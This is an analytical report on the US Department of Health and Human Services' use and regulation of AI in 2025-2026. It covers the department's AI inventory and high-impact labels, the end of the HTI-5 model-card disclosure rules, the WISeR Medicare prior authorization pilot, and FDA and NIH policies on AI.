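The department was also cutting staff. NIH's list of AI uses grew from 82 to 124 while its workforce fell by more than 4,000 to about 17,000, according to Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026). OCR, which enforces the ban on discrimination through hospitals' decision support tools, said it was piloting ChatGPT because of "staffing shortages". In investigations, it used the chatbot to explain legal concepts and find patterns in court rulings on Medicaid.

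Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies AI at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that HHS's public inventory gave more detail than those of many other agencies about each use and the problem it was supposed to solve. It listed, for example, two Palantir tools that the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) used to find grants and job descriptions that conflicted with Trump's orders against diversity programs. Palantir supplied tools for more than 15 of the listed uses.

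HHS also left out the identification numbers that would have let readers match entries from one year to the next, so a renamed tool could look like a new one. Many fields were blank. Only one entry gave the location of a privacy impact assessment, although the law requires agencies to conduct and publish these assessments for technology that collects identifiable personal information. The inventory also omitted HHS's use of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, on its RealFood.gov nutrition website.

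### The dispute over high-impact AI

HHS labeled two of its 447 uses as high-impact. ACF planned to use one of them to verify the identity of adults who apply to care for unaccompanied migrant children. The other was iVeri-Fi, a CMS tool for checking identities in a system that supports eligibility decisions. HHS presumed another 13 uses were high-impact but then decided they did not meet the definition.

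Three other large departments reported much higher shares:

| Department | High-impact share of 2025 inventory |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 59% |
| Justice | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 23% |
| HHS | 0.4% |

The departments do different work, so these figures do not prove that HHS mislabeled its uses. Veterans Affairs runs a national hospital system, while many of HHS's uses are in research or office administration. NASA labeled only one of its 425 uses as high-impact. Still, HHS's figure surprised Wirtschafter because OMB's presumption covers AI that could significantly affect human health and safety, which are central to the department's work.

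The 13 exemptions that critics focused on explain little of the gap. If HHS had labeled all 13 as high-impact, its share would have risen only to 3.4%. It would have needed about 103 high-impact uses to match Homeland Security's share. Most of the difference therefore comes from uses that HHS never presumed to be high-impact.

One of those was a tool for reviewing essays by applicants for health care scholarships. The Health Resources and Services Administration planned to have it "do the first cut at scoring". If a low score could end an application, the tool's output might well be a principal basis for denying someone a scholarship. HHS had given the tool one of the 2024 risk labels, but in 2025 did not list it even as presumed high-impact. The tool was still in development, so HHS had time to reconsider.

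### The tool for separated children's records

One of the 13 exempted uses concerns migrant children whom officials have separated from their parents. Under a legal settlement, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) must send certain information about the parent to ACF's Office of Refugee Resettlement, which cares for the children. CBP sends it as a block of free text and sometimes leaves out required details. The office had tracked this information inconsistently and by hand. A Palantir system now extracts the details and checks whether any are missing, so staff can ask CBP for them sooner.

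Suppose CBP reports that it has separated a six-year-old girl from her father but does not say where he is. If the system works properly, it flags the missing location and an employee asks CBP for it. If the system instead mistakes another building's address in the notice for the father's location, the record looks complete. The employee may then not ask, which could delay the girl's contact with her father.

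The "principal basis" test is met when a system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Deciding whether to look for a child's missing parent clearly could have such an effect, but HHS said that the system's output was not a principal basis for that decision because the system was "narrowly focused on extracting key data points from scanned notices".

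Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, questioned whether this was a faithful reading of the definition or a way to avoid safeguards. He said that the margin for error with these children was extremely low and that HHS had justified its decision in only two sentences. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union complained more broadly that agencies do not publish enough of their analysis for outsiders to check it.

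HHS's reading is reasonable if employees compare every record with the original notice. If they act on the extracted record alone, the output could be the main reason nobody follows up. HHS did not make clear in its brief explanation which they do. It should have explained the change more fully, because it had labeled the same system safety-impacting in 2024 and, as FedScoop noted, the old and new definitions are similar. The high-impact label would have required HHS to test the system for errors like the one in this example and monitor it after deployment.

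HHS gave the same reason for exempting a second ACF tool, which processes reports about the safety of children who have left the department's care. In 2024, HHS had listed a very similar tool that also recommended which reports staff should read first. The 2025 entry mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. Ranking can delay help for a child in danger, so HHS's case for the exemption is much stronger if it removed that function than if the tool still ranks reports and the entry just omits it.

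Because of these decisions, the April 3, 2026, deadline could have required HHS to stop using at most one system, unless HHS had relabeled other tools as high-impact by then. HHS had listed both of its high-impact systems as not yet deployed, although a contractor had been using one of them, iVeri-Fi, since 2024, according to the tool's inventory entry. It is unclear whether iVeri-Fi met the safeguards in time.

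## Looser software rules and AI in Medicare approvals, 2025 to 2026

In December 2025, the month it released its new AI strategy, HHS issued a request for information asking the public how it could speed up the use of AI in clinical care. The request concerned the tools that hospitals, doctors and companies use, not the department's own. HHS asked what was holding back adoption and which of its regulations and payment policies it should change. It also asked how it should address legal questions such as liability, evaluate tools that do not count as medical devices, and support private testing and certification.

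### What HHS heard about clinical AI

Officials discussed the responses on June 25, 2026, at an online event recorded in ONC's *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026). Arman Sharma, whom HHS listed as deputy CAIO a month later, described three requests. Respondents wanted the department's divisions to coordinate and to make clear whom outsiders should contact. They also wanted practical help fitting AI into daily work at clinics and hospitals, and better ways to judge the quality of clinical tools. The last request was in tension with ONC's proposal six months earlier to stop requiring developers to disclose how well their models perform.

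Thomas Keane, the physician who heads ONC, argued for adoption from his own experience, saying that software had helped him find a stroke patient's clot, in a blood vessel one or two millimeters wide, in less than a minute. His deputy, Mark Atalla, argued that AI could hold down costs and cited a study in which an AI program for people at risk of diabetes did no worse than one led by human coaches. The study is useful evidence about coaching but offers little evidence on whether AI can safely diagnose patients or prescribe drugs.

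HHS was already paying for research on those harder tasks. Its agency for high-risk research, ARPA-H, was recruiting teams to build an AI agent for patients with heart failure. The agent would book appointments, give advice on diet, make diagnoses and change prescriptions. Other teams would build software to help people supervise it, and health systems would test it in randomized trials. The Administration for Community Living, which serves older and disabled people, was running a prize competition for tools to help caregivers. Keane named regulation, research and reimbursement as the department's three levers, but said the event would cover only the first two, so it would not address whether Medicare would pay for clinical AI.

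ONC, not the CAIO, was in charge of this work. When HHS returned the CAIO to the CIO's office in March 2026, it kept ONC as the lead for coordinating policy on AI in clinical care. At the June event, Sharma credited ONC with coordinating the request for information and the department's AI efforts more broadly. The CAIO's office had a documented part in the exercise through Sharma, who presented the findings.

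### The end of the disclosure duties

ONC's plan to drop the disclosures was part of a larger proposal, known as HTI-5, to shrink the certification program for medical-record software. It published the proposal on December 29, 2025, and released the final rule on October 26, 2026. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reported that ONC had significantly scaled back its original approach. It did not scale back the part about AI:

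| | Proposal, December 2025 | Final rule, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Certification criteria removed | 34 of 60 | 14 of 60 |
| Criteria revised | 7 | 7 |
| Criteria left unchanged | 19 | 39 |
| Disclosure of source attributes for predictive models | Ends | Ends |
| Developers' duty to manage the models' risks | Ends | Ends |

Most of the changes take effect on December 28, 2026, and a few provisions follow on January 1, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Developers will no longer have to tell users how they built a predictive model, what data they trained it on or how well it works. They also will not have to show certifiers that they are managing its risks, for instance by watching for a decline in accuracy, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

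At the proposal stage, ONC argued that nobody had demonstrated the clinical value of these "model cards" and that removing them fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog essay on AI in health care, reports that ONC justified the final rule by saying that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. ONC also said that FDA and the rule against discrimination in health programs should address the safety of algorithms.

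A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards. Some commenters replied that the cards' main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, not clinicians at the bedside. This answers ONC's first reason well, because the committee that bought a model has time to read about its training data, even if a nurse responding to a sepsis alert does not. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT* acknowledged that the requirements were narrow, but described them as among the only federal transparency rules for health care AI.

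The argument about FDA and discrimination is weaker still. Many decision support tools inside medical records fall outside FDA's device review. The discrimination rule covers them, but without the developer's figures a hospital might never notice a gap between Black and white patients like the one in the sepsis example.

ONC estimated that HTI-5 would save $1.55 billion in present value, or about $108 million a year. That estimate covers the whole rule, so it does not show what the AI disclosures cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of medical-record software, welcomed several changes without singling out the one on AI.

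A hospital can still demand the same information in its purchase contract. A large hospital system has the bargaining power and staff to do this, while a small clinic may have neither. According to its *HTI-5 Final Rule*, ONC wants the certification program to focus on standard connections for exchanging health data. The CAIO had no documented role in the rule, which ONC issued under its own authority over certification.

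### How WISeR works

While ONC was loosening rules for software in hospitals, CMS was bringing AI into Medicare's decisions. Traditional Medicare had seldom required prior authorization. In June 2025, CMS announced a pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, that would require it for selected services. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, found the timing ironic because within days of the announcement CMS was celebrating a pledge by private insurers to cut back on prior authorization.

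WISeR began on January 1, 2026, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers services that CMS considers prone to overuse, including implanted nerve stimulators, steroid injections for back pain, some spinal surgery and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS left out emergency care. Six technology companies review the requests, which pass through these steps:

1. The doctor sends the request and supporting medical records for review. A doctor who skips this step can treat the patient first, but a contractor will then review the claim before Medicare pays it.
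2. The contractor's software compares the records with Medicare's coverage rules. If they match, the contractor can approve the request.
3. If the software does not support approval, a clinician working for the contractor reviews the case. Only a clinician can deny it.
4. After a denial, the doctor can submit more evidence and try again. If the doctor provides the service anyway and Medicare refuses to pay, the patient or doctor can appeal.

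The most disputed feature is that CMS pays the contractors a share of the savings. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that GAO found CMS calculates those savings from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". Critics say this rewards denial. CMS replies that a human clinician must review every denial and that a contractor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

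In a hypothetical example, a contractor that earns 10% of the savings on a $5,000 procedure would get $500 for each denial that stands and nothing for an approval. If it wrongly denied ten patients and two won on appeal, it would still earn $4,000 from the other eight. The appeal rule removes the reward for a wrongful denial only when someone challenges it, and many sick or elderly patients will not. The clinician's review is the stronger safeguard if the clinician has time to read the records and no reason to favor denial.

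### The first year of WISeR

Figures from Texas suggest that the clinicians changed many outcomes. The software approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, according to Nonalgorithmic, which took the figures from the news site Tech Times. So out of every 100 requests, clinicians approved 22 of the 38 that the software had not and denied the other 16.

Those 22 cases should not all be counted as software errors, because a cautious program might pass any unclear request to a person, as CMS would want. The figures show that patients would have lost a lot of care if the software had made the final decision, but not whether the 16 denials were right or how long the 22 patients waited.

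Between January and March, CMS sent warning letters to four of the six contractors in its Medicare prior authorization pilot about late decisions, backlogs, missing paperwork and apparently inaccurate denials. One contractor had launched without a working website where doctors could submit requests. In June, Tahir (2026) reported in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients called the pilot "horrendous" and full of red tape, while federal officials said prior authorization could reduce fraud and contain costs.

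The letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for its records in March. EFF published about 1,000 pages in September. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) described them as evidence of widespread delays and denials, along with reports of patient harm. A second batch, which included the warning letters, followed in October. EFF opposes the way CMS has run the program, and complaints alone cannot show how common harm was. CMS's own letters are stronger evidence, because the agency had good reason to want its pilot to succeed. They also show that CMS was checking its contractors, although it did not tell the public.

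The best evidence on how the pilot affected the amount of care comes from a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, published in JAMA in October. They compared the six pilot states with other states over the pilot's first six months. Steroid injections into the spine fell by about 15% relative to the other states, and other targeted services fell by about 20%, while services outside the pilot did not change significantly. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, pointed out that the data were not limited to Medicare patients. If doctors treated their other patients as before, the fall among Medicare patients was larger than these averages.

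WISeR reduced the use of the services it targeted, but it is unclear how much of the missing care was wasteful. A patient who avoided a useless injection would count toward the reduction, as would one who gave up on a helpful injection after weeks of paperwork. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to track patients' pain, mobility and later treatment.

In June, Democrats in Congress asked CMS for more data on the pilot (Olsen, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, 2026). On July 16, the Senate defeated their attempt to end it in a party-line vote (Olsen, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, 2026). EFF's lawsuit concerned access to records, not CMS's authority to run the program. WISeR was still operating in all six states in November 2026, and CMS had planned from the start to run it until the end of 2031.

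The CAIO had no documented role in designing or supervising WISeR, though the case for one was stronger here than in the rules for hospitals. OMB's memorandum M-25-21 covers AI that contractors use on an agency's behalf, and the software helps decide whether Medicare will pay for treatment. Yet HHS labeled only two uses as high-impact in its 2025 inventory, and WISeR was not one of them. CMS could argue that the software is not a principal basis for any denial because a clinician reviews each one, and the Texas figures partly support this argument. But a contractor's clinicians could come to rely on the software, and without the label HHS did not have to apply the safeguards that might reveal this.

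### AI in medical devices, drug applications and grant proposals

Developers want to keep improving AI products after FDA has approved them, but a company normally needs FDA's permission again before it makes a significant change to a device. Congress created an alternative in 2022, the predetermined change control plan. FDA finalized its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

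A plan has three parts: a description of the changes the developer intends to make, the methods for carrying out and testing each one, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The developer can then release updates without a new application if they stay within the plan and pass its tests.

A hypothetical program flags possible strokes on brain scans from two makes of scanner. Its plan lets the developer retrain the model and add a third make. For each make, a new version must catch at least 90% of strokes in a test set of 400 scans and wrongly flag at most 12% of 600 scans without strokes.

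| Proposed update | Test result | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model on scans from more hospitals | Catches 372 strokes (93%) and wrongly flags 60 scans (10%) | Release it without a new application |
| Add the third make of scanner | Catches 380 strokes (95%) but wrongly flags 90 scans (15%) | Keep the old version and try again |
| Look for brain tumors as well | None, because the plan does not cover tumors | Apply to FDA again |

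The second update finds more strokes than the first but still fails, because the developer agreed to both limits in advance. This stops a company from choosing the most favorable measure after seeing the results, but the protection depends on the quality of the tests. If the 400 stroke scans include few young patients, for example, a new version could get worse for them and still pass.

For drugs, FDA's main document is a draft guidance from January 2025 on AI that companies use to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first defines the question it wants to answer and the model's exact role in answering it. It then judges the risk by how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. Next it plans how to show that the model is credible for that role, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the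 model is good enough.

In FDA's example, a company is testing a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction and wants to use a model to decide which trial participants can go home after a dose and which must stay for monitoring. If the decision depends only on the model, both the model's influence and the consequences of an error are high, so the company needs strong evidence. It could lower the risk by basing the decision on another test as well. The draft sets no fixed accuracy standard and encourages companies to consult FDA early. It does not cover AI used to discover drugs.

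The CAIO had no documented part in either document. Both concern companies' products and evidence, not FDA's own tools such as Elsa.

In July 2025, NIH set a policy to restrict AI-written grant applications, after some researchers had submitted very large numbers of applications, in one case more than 40 in a single round. Since September 25, 2025, it has refused to consider applications substantially written by AI and has limited each lead researcher to six applications a year. The numerical limit is much easier to enforce, because NIH cannot reliably prove that AI wrote an application. NIH set the policy itself, again with no documented role for the CAIO.
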